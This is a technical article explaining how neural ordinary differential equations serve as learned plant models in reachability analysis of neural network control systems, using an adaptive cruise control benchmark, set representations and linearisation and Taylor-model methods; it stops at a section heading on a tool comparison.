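# Neural ODEs as plant models in the reachability analysis of neural network control systems

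## The control loop, the plant and the reachable set

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system can get into from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove that a machine stays safe, for instance that a car never comes too close to the car in front. When a neural network controls the machine, the computation needs both the network and a model of the machine. Control engineers call the machine, or its model, the plant. Usually the model is a differential equation derived from physics. When nobody can write down a usable equation, engineers can instead train a second neural network on recorded data. The resulting model is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE.

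The demand for proofs comes from the weaknesses of learned controllers. They are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and hostile changes to their inputs can mislead them (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). A proof of safety has to cover the network and the plant together, because the network alone does not determine whether a command is safe. Braking gently is sensible with 100 metres of clear road ahead but dangerous with 20, and the distance left a second later depends on how the car responds.

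### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control is a standard test case. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it as one of 12 benchmarks in a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. A lead car drives ahead, and the "ego" car, the one under control, follows. Three numbers describe each car: its position p, velocity v and acceleration a. For the ego car they change according to

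dp/dt = v

dv/dt = a

da/dt = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v²

where u is the acceleration that the controller commands. The third line describes a delayed response: leaving drag aside, the actual acceleration closes about 63% of its gap to the commanded one in half a second. The last term is air drag. The lead car has the same three equations with a command of its own. All six numbers together are the state x, and all six equations together are the plant, dx/dt = f(x, u). The function f is the vector field, which gives the rate of change at each state.

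The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap to the lead car (1.4 seconds), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, so it does not receive the full state. Its one output is u. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) describe the general case, in which a measurement function gives y = h(x) and the network maps y to the control input, written here as u = N(y). The plant and controller connected in this way form a neural network control system.

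The network produces a new output only once per control period δ, which is 0.1 seconds for the car. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, define the loop step by step. At time iδ, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the network takes in the current values and computes u(iδ). From then until (i+1)δ the plant follows

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(iδ))

with the input held constant. At 30 metres per second the car covers three metres on each command, with no correction on the way. An analysis that leaves out the hold is about a slightly different system. This happens in practice: immrax, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, supports only continuous feedback, so its developers ran the benchmarks without the hold.

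Huang and colleagues also require f to be Lipschitz continuous in x, meaning that the values of f at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those states. Together with continuity in u, this condition guarantees exactly one trajectory from each starting state.

### The safety question

In the benchmark, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, moving at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The ego car starts between 10 and 11 metres along, moving at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Both start with zero acceleration. The initial set X₀ contains every combination of these values. The lead car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2, and the ego car has to stay a safe distance behind it for the next five seconds, or 50 control periods.

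The ego car keeps its distance if the gap never falls below 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the minimum gap is 52 metres. The unsafe set contains the states where the gap is below the minimum for the car's speed. This rule is much stricter than avoiding a collision, since a car can be in the unsafe set without having hit anything. The starting gap is between 79 and 100 metres, so every trajectory begins outside the unsafe set.

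Write φ(x₀, t) for the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x₀. The reachable set at time t is then

R(t) = {φ(x₀, t) : x₀ in X₀}

and the reachable tube over an interval [0, T] is the union of the sets R(t) for all t in that interval. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, use a slightly wider definition. They add a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, which may take any value in a fixed set at any moment, and their reachable set covers every possible course of the disturbance as well as every starting state.

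In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan state the safety question as whether any trajectory that starts in a given initial set reaches a given unsafe set within a time horizon T. Such a trajectory exists exactly when the reachable tube overlaps the unsafe set.

Simulation is a poor way to check for violations. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a small system that switches between four sets of equations, or modes. Only six of their 5,000 simulations from random starting points entered one particular mode, so a fault confined to that mode would be easy to miss. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

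### Computing a set that is too large

Exact reachability is undecidable for most nonlinear plants, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. An over-approximation can still prove safety, because if it does not intersect the unsafe set, no trajectory can enter the unsafe set.

A method is sound if its computed set provably contains every trajectory that the given model can follow from the input set. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) describes its method as sound but incomplete, meaning that the computed set may also contain points that no starting state leads to. If the computed set overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may therefore contain real trajectories or only these extra points, and the computed set alone does not show which.

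Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual trajectory that violates the specification. CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes it with sets, because ordinary numerical simulation is not sound. If none does, CORA attempts a proof. In the 2026 results of Sasaki and colleagues, CORA verified 14 of 23 benchmark instances (one of them only for a smaller initial set), falsified seven and left two unknown. In one of the unknown instances, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, the simulations look stable but the computed set explodes.

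The computation moves forward one control period at a time. In the scheme that Huang and colleagues use, each period starts with a set Xᵢ of possible states. The tool computes a set Uᵢ that contains every output the network can produce for those states. It then over-approximates the plant's motion during the period for every state in Xᵢ and every input in Uᵢ, and the set at the end of the period becomes Xᵢ₊₁. For the cruise control this happens 50 times, and each period starts from the whole set that the previous one produced, including states that only the over-approximation added.

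More precision is lost if Uᵢ is a bare interval, because the tool then has to combine every state with every input. For example, it pairs a car close behind its leader with a command that the network would give only to a car far back. Huang and colleagues limit this loss by enclosing the network's output in a polynomial of the state plus an error interval, which keeps much of the link between a state and its command.

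### Boxes, zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

How much padding builds up depends heavily on the shapes that a tool uses to store its sets.

A **box** is an interval for each variable. In the plane it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The initial set of the cruise control is a box. Boxes take little computation, but they cannot represent relations between variables, for example that faster ego cars are further along the road.

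A **zonotope** is a centre plus a bounded combination of generator vectors, c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every coefficient α between −1 and 1. In the plane, sweeping the centre back and forth along one vector gives a line segment, sweeping that segment along a second vector gives a parallelogram, and sweeping the parallelogram along a third gives a hexagon. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, plot an example with the centre (2, 1) and the generators (1, 3), (−2, 0), (3, −1) and (−1, 2). This zonotope is a slanted octagon with an area of 128, and the smallest box around it has an area of 168. The box is larger because it ignores that the two coordinates share the same coefficients.

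A **star set** is also a centre plus a combination of vectors, but its coefficients satisfy linear constraints that the user can choose. Althoff and colleagues allow any condition on the coefficients. A star set looks like a zonotope with pieces removed by straight cuts. With the centre (0, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, the star set is a triangle. No zonotope can be a triangle, because a zonotope looks the same after half a turn.

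A **Taylor model** is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds its error. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the polynomial s − s³/3 with the interval [−0.004, 0.004] is a Taylor model of tanh(s), because the function always lies within 0.004 of the polynomial. The reachable set of a nonlinear plant generally bends as time passes. A Taylor model can bend with it, but boxes, zonotopes and star sets with linear constraints cannot, because they are convex, meaning that they have no dents.

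### The wrapping effect

If a plant rotates a square with sides of length 1, parallel to the axes, by 45 degrees in one time step, the square ends up standing on a corner. The smallest box around it, with sides parallel to the axes, then has sides longer by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, as Rump and Kashiwagi point out. The box has twice the area of the square, although the real set has not grown. In the next step the tool rotates the whole box, including its empty corners, and needs a new box with sides of length 2. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box has sides of length 16. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation as a simple example of exponential growth.

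This growth, caused by repeatedly wrapping each enclosure in another simple shape, is called the wrapping effect. It can make a proof fail even when the system is stable. Revol (2022) notes in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* that iterating xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + b can produce a sequence that converges in exact arithmetic but diverges in interval arithmetic. For example, if the plant also shrinks the rotating square by 20% at every turn, the true square is about 0.01 wide after 20 steps, but the computed box is nearly 12 wide.

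Zonotopes avoid this wrapping effect because a tool can rotate their generators instead of drawing a new box. But each time step adds generators for disturbances and errors, so tools limit their number by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one. This brings the wrapping effect back, and Althoff and colleagues note that smaller time steps then no longer generally reduce the error. For linear time-invariant plants, rearranging the computation removes the problem.

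In a control loop, the handover between network and plant can also add padding. Zhang and colleagues observe that if a tool for networks is simply connected to a tool for plants, the combined sets become loose after a few control periods, even when each tool is tight on its own.

### When the vector field is a network

In all 12 competition benchmarks, the plant is a formula that a person wrote. Verification software is designed for plants in this form. For example, *Neural Network Control Systems*, a manual page for the verification tool NNV, uses a pendulum-like system as its sample nonlinear plant, and the user types in the system's equations, including dx₂/dt = −9.81 sin(x₁) + u.

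A neural ODE is a differential equation dz/dt = g(z) in which g is a neural network. Researchers introduced the idea in 2018 as a new design for networks: in place of a fixed stack of layers, the network specifies a rate of change, and a numerical solver follows it through time. Take two states, z₁ and z₂, and one hidden layer of three neurons with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. In matrix form the model is dz/dt = W tanh(Vz + b) + c. Written out in full, it is

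dz₁/dt = w₁₁ tanh(v₁₁z₁ + v₁₂z₂ + b₁) + w₁₂ tanh(v₂₁z₁ + v₂₂z₂ + b₂) + w₁₃ tanh(v₃₁z₁ + v₃₂z₂ + b₃) + c₁

dz₂/dt = w₂₁ tanh(v₁₁z₁ + v₁₂z₂ + b₁) + w₂₂ tanh(v₂₁z₁ + v₂₂z₂ + b₂) + w₂₃ tanh(v₃₁z₁ + v₃₂z₂ + b₃) + c₂

Both lines contain the same three tanh terms and differ only in how they weight and shift them. Training sets the 17 constants. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write out the same pattern with five hidden neurons. To serve as a plant, the model also needs an input u, which enters each tanh alongside z₁ and z₂.

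This is an ordinary differential equation with a Lipschitz continuous right-hand side, so each starting state has one trajectory, and the definitions of reachable set, reachable tube and soundness apply unchanged. In the cruise control equations, the number 0.0001 is an air drag coefficient, which an engineer can compare with the measured drag of a real car. The 17 constants above have no such individual physical meaning, because they were chosen only to make the model fit its data. Soundness also concerns only the model that the tool receives. How do the computation and the value of the resulting proof change when f is itself a trained network?

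## What a neural ODE plant is and why one is learned

A neural ODE plant is a differential equation

dx/dt = g(x, u)

in which g is wholly or partly a trained neural network. Because the controller holds u constant within each control period, du/dt = 0, and the input can count as part of the state. The combined vector (x, u) follows

d(x, u)/dt = (g(x, u), 0)

until the period ends and the controller overwrites u. This restores the basic form dz/dt = g(z), which has no separate input. The price is one extra dimension for each input. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, present a verification tool for neural ODEs and test it on a learned cruise control plant with eight states: the usual six and one for each car's command.

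### Fitting the vector field to trajectories

The training data are recordings of the machine's state at a series of times and of the inputs it received. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) named the models and described how to train them. At each training step, a numerical solver integrates the current version of g from a recorded state to predict later states. The training program compares these predictions with the recorded states, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

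The model dz/dt = θz, which has a single weight θ, shows how training works. Suppose the only recording is one in which z falls from 1 to 0.5 in one second. With θ = −1, the model predicts e⁻¹, or about 0.368, which is too low. The derivative of the squared error with respect to θ is about −0.097, so training raises θ until it settles near −0.693 and the curve passes through the measurement.

A real network has far more weights, and their effect on the prediction passes through every step of the solver. One way to get the derivatives is to store all the intermediate steps and differentiate through them, which takes a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues instead use the adjoint a(t), which measures how much the loss would change if the state at time t moved slightly. Its value at the end of the recording follows directly from the prediction error. Before that it obeys

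da/dt = −aᵀ ∂g/∂z

and a solver integrates this equation backwards in time. The derivative for the weights is the integral of aᵀ ∂g/∂θ along the trajectory. In the example above, a is −0.264 at the end, and the integral gives the same −0.097. The memory needed does not grow with the number of steps. The saving in computation is smaller than Chen and colleagues first reported. In their test the backward pass needed about 0.8 times as many network evaluations as the forward pass, and the earlier figure of roughly half came from a logging bug that other researchers found in 2026.

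Gradient matching is a shortcut that compares g(x, u) directly with the measured rate of change, so it needs no solver during training. But rates of change are hard to measure. If a sensor gives positions to within 1 centimetre every 0.02 seconds, the speed computed from two neighbouring readings can be wrong by 1 metre per second. Small errors in the rate also add up once the model runs on its own predictions, so some researchers train the model to match both the measured rates and the measured states.

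### An older idea

The name "neural ODE" dates from 2018, but Ramiro Rico-Martínez and colleagues used the method in 1992 on measurements of copper dissolving in an electrochemical cell. *Identification of Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, a follow-up by Farber, Lapedes and colleagues, an overlapping group, explains how it works. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta step, a standard formula for solving differential equations, predicts the next state from four evaluations of the vector field. The group used the same network for all four evaluations and trained the whole step to predict the next measured state, so the data needed to include only states, not their rates of change.

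They tried a variant of this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-dimensional system that settles into a repeating cycle. The training set had 240 points, all on the cycle. The learned equation reproduced both the cycle and the unstable rest point inside it, where there were no data. This is encouraging, but a smooth two-dimensional system is among the easiest cases for extrapolation.

Wang and Lin published "Runge Kutta Neural Networks" in 1998, according to *System Identification with Time-Aware Neural Sequence Models* (2019). The 2018 work made it practical to train with ready-made solvers, including those that choose their own step size, and free software followed. The older design is still in use. In *Some of the variables, some of the parameters, some of the times*, Malani, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) build their networks around a Runge-Kutta step and differentiate through the stored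 steps. Ioannis Kevrekidis co-wrote both this paper and the 1992 paper.

### How accurate current models are

*Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, lists applications in power systems, robotics and the study of structures. The most detailed recent figures for a controlled machine come from *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), in which Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues fitted a neural ODE to a simulated race car with six state variables, sliding tyres, a limited steering rate and a delayed motor. They trained it on stretches of ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. They then ran the model for one second without correction, in which time the car travels 4 metres at the test speed. The median position error was 8.5 centimetres, and 5% of the errors were above 14.1 centimetres.

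A control loop also depends on how the plant responds to its input. The learned car model was less accurate here, with a median relative error of 8.4% in the derivative of g with respect to u, although the derivative's direction was almost perfect.

*Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) compares a learned model of an electrical circuit with the true circuit, using five values that measure how strongly changes in the state affect the output. The largest value is 2.703 for the model and 2.659 for the circuit, and the smallest two agree to three decimals. In *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026), a controller used a learned model to steer the budworm equation, an insect population model with tipping points, towards chosen targets. It came within 5% for 90% of the targets and within 2% for 77%.

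These models predict well, but a safety proof has to cover the worst case, and the figures are only medians and percentages of test cases.

### The argument for learning a plant

The case for using such a model in verification runs as follows:

1. Reachability tools need a differential equation.
2. For many plants there is none, or the available one is too awkward to analyse.
3. Engineers can record the plant's trajectories.
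4. So they should fit a differential equation to the recordings and verify that.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) use the physical equations for a quadrotor but allow a learned neural ODE for robots that push and handle objects, where analytic models may be unavailable.

Reachability tools need an explicit model, which can be either a differential equation or a formula that gives the next state from the current one. Falsification, the search for a single trajectory that breaks the specification, needs only the ability to run experiments on the system, as Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) point out in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*.

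There is good evidence that some plants lack a usable equation. Malani and colleagues give the growth rates of microbes and the rates of chemical reactions as examples. Using a wrong equation can also do harm. Vamsi and colleagues tested a safety filter, a program that overrides a planner's commands when they look dangerous. The filter used a simple car model that left out tyre sliding and motor delay. With this filter, the car crashed or left the track in 70 of 200 runs at 4 metres per second, compared with 12 with no filter. Their filter built on a neural ODE had no unsafe runs. However, the two filters differ in design as well as in their car model, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the learned plant.

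Most of these experiments also used systems whose equations were already known, including the race car, the circuit, the budworm population, the Van der Pol oscillator and the cruise control. Researchers choose such systems because they can then measure the model's error. The results show that the method can recover a known equation, but they are weaker evidence about plants whose equations are unknown.

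A claim that an existing equation is too awkward to analyze should be backed by a comparison with the neural ODE that would replace it, which may be awkward too. Kötz and colleagues, for example, train a neural ODE and then replace it with a short formula fitted to its output. They accept some loss of accuracy because searching for violations directly on the network would be much harder.

Trajectories are easy to record, but it is hard to get ones that show how the input affects the plant. Suppose the true plant is dv/dt = −v + 2u and every recording comes from a controller that sets u = −v. The data then satisfy dv/dt = −3v, so they also fit dv/dt = −2v + u and dv/dt = −3v + 0u, in which the input has no effect. The three models give different results once the controller changes, but more data from the same controller would not show which one is correct.

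For this reason Vamsi and colleagues started the simulated car in random states, applied random inputs, held each one constant with a little jitter, and recorded short trajectories, rather than logging a controller. This is harmless in a simulator but dangerous with a real car at full speed near an obstacle, and those are the states a safety proof most needs to cover. *Augmented Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Power System Identification* (2025) notes that power system data often contain only the inputs and some measurements, not the full state.

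The last step, from a good fit to a verified plant, is the weakest. Kötz and colleagues run every violation they find in the model on the original system, and if it does not occur there, they add the new recording to the training data. One experiment can check a violation because it is a single trajectory, but no number of experiments can check a safety proof this way, since it covers infinitely many trajectories and so needs a bound on the model error.

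### Continuous or discrete time

The main alternative is to learn a step map, a network that takes the current state and input and returns the state one control period later. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, use the form

xₜ₊₁ = N(xₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where ε is the error of the network. They assume that a bound on ε is given.

A step map describes the plant only at the sample times, while a differential equation also describes what happens between them. For example, if samples are taken 0.1 seconds apart, a sinusoidal oscillation that repeats every 0.2 seconds and is zero at one sample will be zero at all of them, however high its peaks are.

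How much this matters depends on the plant. In the cruise control example, suppose the two cars' speeds never differ by more than 5 metres per second and the ego car's acceleration stays within 3 metres per second squared. The margin between the actual gap and the required minimum can then shrink by at most 0.92 metres in one control period, so adding a metre to the required gap would make a proof at the sample times sufficient. But the speed and acceleration limits have to come from outside the step map.

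Irregularly sampled data are a stronger reason to learn in continuous time. Malani and colleagues explain that a step map needs either measurements at fixed intervals or the interval length as an additional input. With a learned vector field, the solver integrates to the time of the next measurement. An engineer can also change the control period from 0.1 to 0.07 seconds without retraining, provided the solver's error during training was small.

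Older work by Farber and colleagues gives another reason, which is that learned step maps cannot capture some features of a continuous system's long-term behaviour. Two trajectories of a well-behaved differential equation never merge, so the true step map always sends different states to different states. A network trained as a step map can send different states to the same state. Finally, a neural ODE is still an ODE, so existing reachability software can in principle handle it.

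The step map is simpler than a neural ODE and takes less computation. It needs one network evaluation per period, while a single Runge-Kutta step needs four. The verification tool only has to bound the network's output, with no integration error to enclose, and it analyses exactly the model that was trained. Shen and Chou use discrete models for planning ahead and differential equations for the fast control loop underneath. The step map is probably the better choice for a plant with regularly sampled data, a fixed control period and known limits on its speed.

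### Keeping the known physics

Few plants are completely unknown. Even if nobody can describe the tyres of a car, its velocity is still the derivative of its position. A partly learned plant keeps such equations and uses a network only for the rest. Malani and colleagues distinguish several ways to combine the two. Suppose an engineer knows how the cruise control car responds to commands but does not know its air drag. The first two equations, dp/dt = v and dv/dt = a, stay as they are, and the third could take one of these forms:

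| Form | Equation for da/dt | What the network n supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | −2a + 2u + n(v) | A missing term |
| Multiplicative | (−2a + 2u) · n(v) | A correction to the strength of a known term |
| Compositional | −2a + 2u − n(v)v² | An unknown quantity inside a known law |

For this car the additive form is a natural choice, and training should bring n(v) close to −0.0001v². The multiplicative form fits poorly because drag slows the car even when −2a + 2u is zero. An additive network can also correct errors in the known part if its inputs include the variables those errors depend on, whereas a network inside a fixed law can produce only what that law allows.

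Kötz and colleagues write the additive form as dx/dt = f_k + f_θ, where f_k is known and f_θ is learned, and report that it reduces the data needed and improves predictions outside the training data. For systems with second or higher derivatives, they keep the known relations between successive derivatives, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and learn only the function that gives the highest derivative. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues treat the cruise control plant similarly.

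Keeping the known equations helps verification because they have no model error. In the example, all of the error enters through the third line. If that line is wrong by a constant 0.1 and the commands stay the same, the predicted position is off by about half a metre after five seconds. In a fully learned plant, the equations for position and velocity would also have errors, and the model could even predict that the car's position changes while its velocity is zero.

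### Neural ODEs as controllers

A neural ODE can also be the controller. The two cases are easy to confuse, above all in the cartpole benchmark, in which a cart has to move back and forth to keep a pole upright. Sayed and colleagues list it among their "pure neural ODE" benchmarks, with 12 states. Only four of these describe the physical system: the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. They follow the standard equations of mechanics. The other eight, written h, are internal states of the controller and follow

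dh/dt = −h + tanh(W_rec h + W_in p + b)

where p contains the four physical states. The controller's output is u = tanh(W_out h), a number between −1 and 1, and the force on the cart is 10u newtons. The matrices and b contain 112 trained constants, and all of them belong to the controller. There is no control period, because the force changes continuously.

This difference affects what a proof means, because a learned plant approximates a system that exists independently of it, while the controller's equation is itself the design that engineers can put into the machine. The controller in the machine would deviate from that equation only through errors in running a continuous equation on a digital computer. A proof for the cartpole therefore shows that a tool can handle a 12-dimensional equation with a network in it, but it is no evidence about learned plants.

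### The control loop as one long network

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a general neural ODE as any sequence of layers in which at least one is a neural ODE and the others, if there are any, are ordinary network layers. The definition covers image classifiers with a continuous layer in the middle. It also covers a neural network control system, if the plant is a neural ODE. The trick is to unroll the loop, that is, to write out each control period as a new stretch of network. One period consists of two operations:

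x → (x, N(h(x))) → (x(δ), u)

Here h is again the measurement function. The controller's layers compute u, and the continuous layer moves the plant forward by δ. The state must be carried past the controller unchanged because the continuous layer also takes it as input. Ordinary layers can do this with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The new state then enters the next copy of the controller. For the cruise control, 50 periods give a chain of 50 identical copies of the controller alternating with 50 identical copies of the continuous layer.

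Unrolling lets one procedure handle both classifiers and control loops. The procedure goes through the layers in order and passes the set that leaves each layer to the next. Unrolling does not make the sets tighter, since the chain has the same 50 handovers between controller and plant as the loop. Sayed and colleagues organise the computation differently, treating control loops as a separate class. When a continuous layer represents a plant, the tool needs the reachable tube for the whole control period, because the car could violate its minimum gap at any moment, whereas in a classifier it needs only the reachable set at the end of the layer.

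## Computing the reachable set of a learned vector field

Reachability software applies the same steps to a learned vector field as to one derived from physics, but the amount of computation and over-approximation in each step differs. Both depend mainly on whether the network contains activation functions, because a network without them is a linear plant.

### Networks without activation functions

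With two layers and no activation functions, the vector field is g(x) = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Multiplying out gives

dx/dt = Ax + c, with A = W₂W₁ and c = W₂b₁ + b₂

The test models of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues include a two-dimensional spiral of this kind with ten hidden neurons. Its 52 trained constants reduce to six, four in A and two in c, and the computation is then the same as for an analytic linear plant.

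A linear equation has an explicit solution,

x(t) = e^(At) x(0) + d(t)

where e^(At) is the matrix exponential, I + At + (At)²/2 + …, and d(t) is a shift caused by c that is the same for every starting state. To move a star set forward by time t, the tool multiplies its centre and its vectors by e^(At) and adds d(t) to the centre. The constraints on the coefficients stay as they are. Apart from rounding, the result is exactly the reachable set at time t, so there is no wrapping effect. In the cruise control example without air drag, da/dt = −2a + 2u. Accelerations that are spread over 1 metre per second squared at the start of a control period are spread over e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, at the end of it, if the command is the same for all of them.

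Even for a linear model, the computed reachable tube is not exact. Trajectories curve during a time step, so tools take the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step (the smallest set without dents that contains both) and enlarge it slightly. The computation is still fast. *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, reports zonotope computations in up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds. However, a linear model cannot represent tyres that start to slide, or any other effect that behaves differently in kind from one state to another.

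### Linearising at the centre of the set

With activation functions there is generally no solution formula. NNV's tutorial *Neural ODEs* passes these models to CORA, whose basic method comes from Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. For one short time step, the method replaces the vector field with a linear one and then enlarges the result to cover the difference. But the size of the difference depends on which states the system visits during the step, and those states depend on the difference. The method gets around this by guessing a bound and checking it:

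1. Take the centre of the set, move it forward by half a time step, and linearise the vector field there.
2. Propagate the zonotope with the matrix exponential, as if the plant were linear.
3. Choose an allowed linearisation error and enlarge the set by the effect it would have.
4. Bound the true linearisation error over this enlarged set. If the bound exceeds the allowance, split the starting zonotope in two and begin again with each half.
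5. Otherwise, add the effect of the bounded error to the propagated zonotope.

For equation i, the error bounded in step 4 is the Lagrange remainder,

½ (x − x\*)ᵀ Jᵢ (x − x\*)

where x\* is the linearisation point and Jᵢ contains the second derivatives of the i-th component of g at some point between x and x\*. The tool does not know which point, so it uses the largest absolute value that each second derivative can take anywhere in the set. The remainder grows with the square of the distance from x\*, and Althoff and colleagues prove that linearising at the centre makes their bound as small as possible.

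The smallest learned vector field has one neuron, dx/dt = w₂ tanh(w₁x). Its second derivative is w₂w₁² tanh″(w₁x), and |tanh″| is never more than 0.77. Over a set of radius r around the linearisation point, the remainder is therefore at most

0.385 · |w₂| · w₁² · r²

Take w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so that dx/dt = −tanh(2x), and let x start between 0.4 and 0.6. For a time step of 0.1 seconds the linearisation point is 0.462, and the linear approximation is

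dx/dt ≈ −0.728 − 0.941(x − 0.462)

This moves the interval to [0.336, 0.518]. Suppose the tool allows an error of 0.03 in the rate of change. Then x stays within 0.139 of the linearisation point throughout the step. At that radius the formula gives a remainder just below 0.03, so the tool accepts the step. Over 0.1 seconds, this error can move x by a little less than 0.003, so the final enclosure is [0.333, 0.521]. This equation has an exact solution, which gives [0.337, 0.519]. The computed interval is about 3% too wide after one step, and the next step starts from this wider interval.

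Real computations repeat this many times. The NNV tutorial analyses a network with five states over ten seconds, using 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. It also sets a zonotope order of 20, which means at most 20 generators per dimension, or 100 in total.

### What changes when the equations are learned

A neural ODE plant for the cruise control could have the same six states and two commands, with a network supplying all six equations. The steps then compare as follows:

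| Step | Cruise control equations | Fully learned plant |
|---|---|---|
| Linearise | Four of the six equations are already linear | All six equations need derivatives through every layer |
| Propagate | Most entries of A are zero | Generally no entry of A is zero |
| Bound the remainder | Two non-zero second derivatives, both constant at −0.0002 | Up to 216 different second derivatives, all varying with the state |
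| Add it back | Padding enters through two equations | Padding enters through all six equations |

The two second derivatives in the middle column come from the air drag of the two cars. If a car's speed is known to within 1 metre per second, the remainder is at most 0.0001 metres per second cubed, which is negligible. In the learned plant, every variable feeds into every neuron and every neuron feeds into every equation. With one hidden layer, the second derivative of gᵢ with respect to xⱼ and xₖ is

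Σₘ wᵢₘ vₘⱼ vₘₖ tanh″(sₘ)

where m runs over the neurons and sₘ is the input to neuron m. Interval arithmetic bounds the terms of this sum one at a time. It may combine the worst case for one neuron with the worst case for another, even though no single state produces both.

Keeping the known equations avoids much of this. For example, the networks in the learned cruise control plants of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues take only the two accelerations and the two commands as inputs.

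The trained weights also affect the remainder directly. In the formula for one neuron, doubling w₂ doubles the bound, but doubling w₁ quadruples it. The training data may barely constrain these weights. For example, 4 tanh(x) and tanh(4x) both have slope 4 at zero, and for x between −0.05 and 0.05 they differ by little more than 1%. Recordings from that range would hardly distinguish them, yet the bound for the second is four times as large. The curvature of a learned plant therefore depends partly on how training happened to set the weights, unlike that of an analytic plant, which is a property of the machine. Penalising large weights during training should make a plant easier to verify, provided the model still fits.

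A second hidden layer can further increase the bound on the second derivative. For w₃ tanh(w₂ tanh(w₁x)), the chain rule gives a bound of 0.77 · |w₃| · w₁² · |w₂| · (|w₂| + 1). With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 1, this is about 18.5, compared with 3.1 for tanh(2x).

Because the remainder depends on r², halving the set in every direction cuts the remainder to a quarter. But this splits a set in n dimensions into 2ⁿ pieces, which is 4,096 for the 12-dimensional cartpole. CORA's method splits only one generator at a time, which takes less computation but shrinks the set in only one direction.

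This method assumes that the second derivatives exist. They do not exist at the corners of a ReLU network, so the method does not apply directly. One alternative is to treat the network as a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between linear equations.

### Integrating with Taylor models

Flow\* and JuliaReach, two other reachability tools, can follow a curved set without straightening it. They write the state at time t as a polynomial in t and in the starting state x₀, plus an error interval. To find the polynomial, they use the integral form of the differential equation,

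x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ g(x(s)) ds

They put a first guess for x(s) into the right-hand side, integrate, and use the result as the next guess. Each round makes the polynomial accurate to a higher power of t. Then they look for an error interval and check it much as CORA checks its allowed error.

Take dx/dt = −tanh(x) with x₀ between −0.5 and 0.5. On this range tanh(x) lies within 0.004 of x − x³/3. Starting from the guess x(s) = x₀, one round of integration gives

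x(t) ≈ x₀ − t(x₀ − x₀³/3)

Suppose that the true solution stays within 0.003 of this polynomial for the first 0.1 seconds. Putting the polynomial and this assumed error back into the integral gives a new error with three parts: at most 0.0004 from replacing tanh with a cubic, 0.0023 from ignoring the motion of x during the step, and 0.0003 from the assumed error itself. The total is just under 0.003, which proves the assumption. At the end of the step, x is therefore within 0.003 of 0.9x₀ + x₀³/30, a formula that still relates each starting state to its final state.

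An analytic plant is often already polynomial. In the cruise control equations, substituting a polynomial for v in −0.0001v² gives another polynomial, and the tool only has to cut off the highest powers. In a network, the tool must first replace every activation function with a polynomial and an error interval. If the network has two hidden layers and a cubic replaces each tanh, the composition already has degree nine. Moving the higher terms into the error interval loses precision, but keeping them takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. A polynomial of degree 8 has at most 165 terms in time and two states, but can have 203,490 in time and 12 states.

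There is a way to get polynomial equations back. Manganaris and colleagues describe an early method for controllers that relies on the fact that the sigmoid function satisfies a quadratic differential equation. The same is true of tanh, so a learned plant could use it too. If y = tanh(w₁x), then dx/dt = w₂tanh(w₁x) becomes

dx/dt = w₂y

dy/dt = w₁w₂ y(1 − y²)

No tanh is left, but each neuron has become an extra state. The two-dimensional spiral with ten hidden neurons would have 12 states.

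### A comparison of tools from 2022

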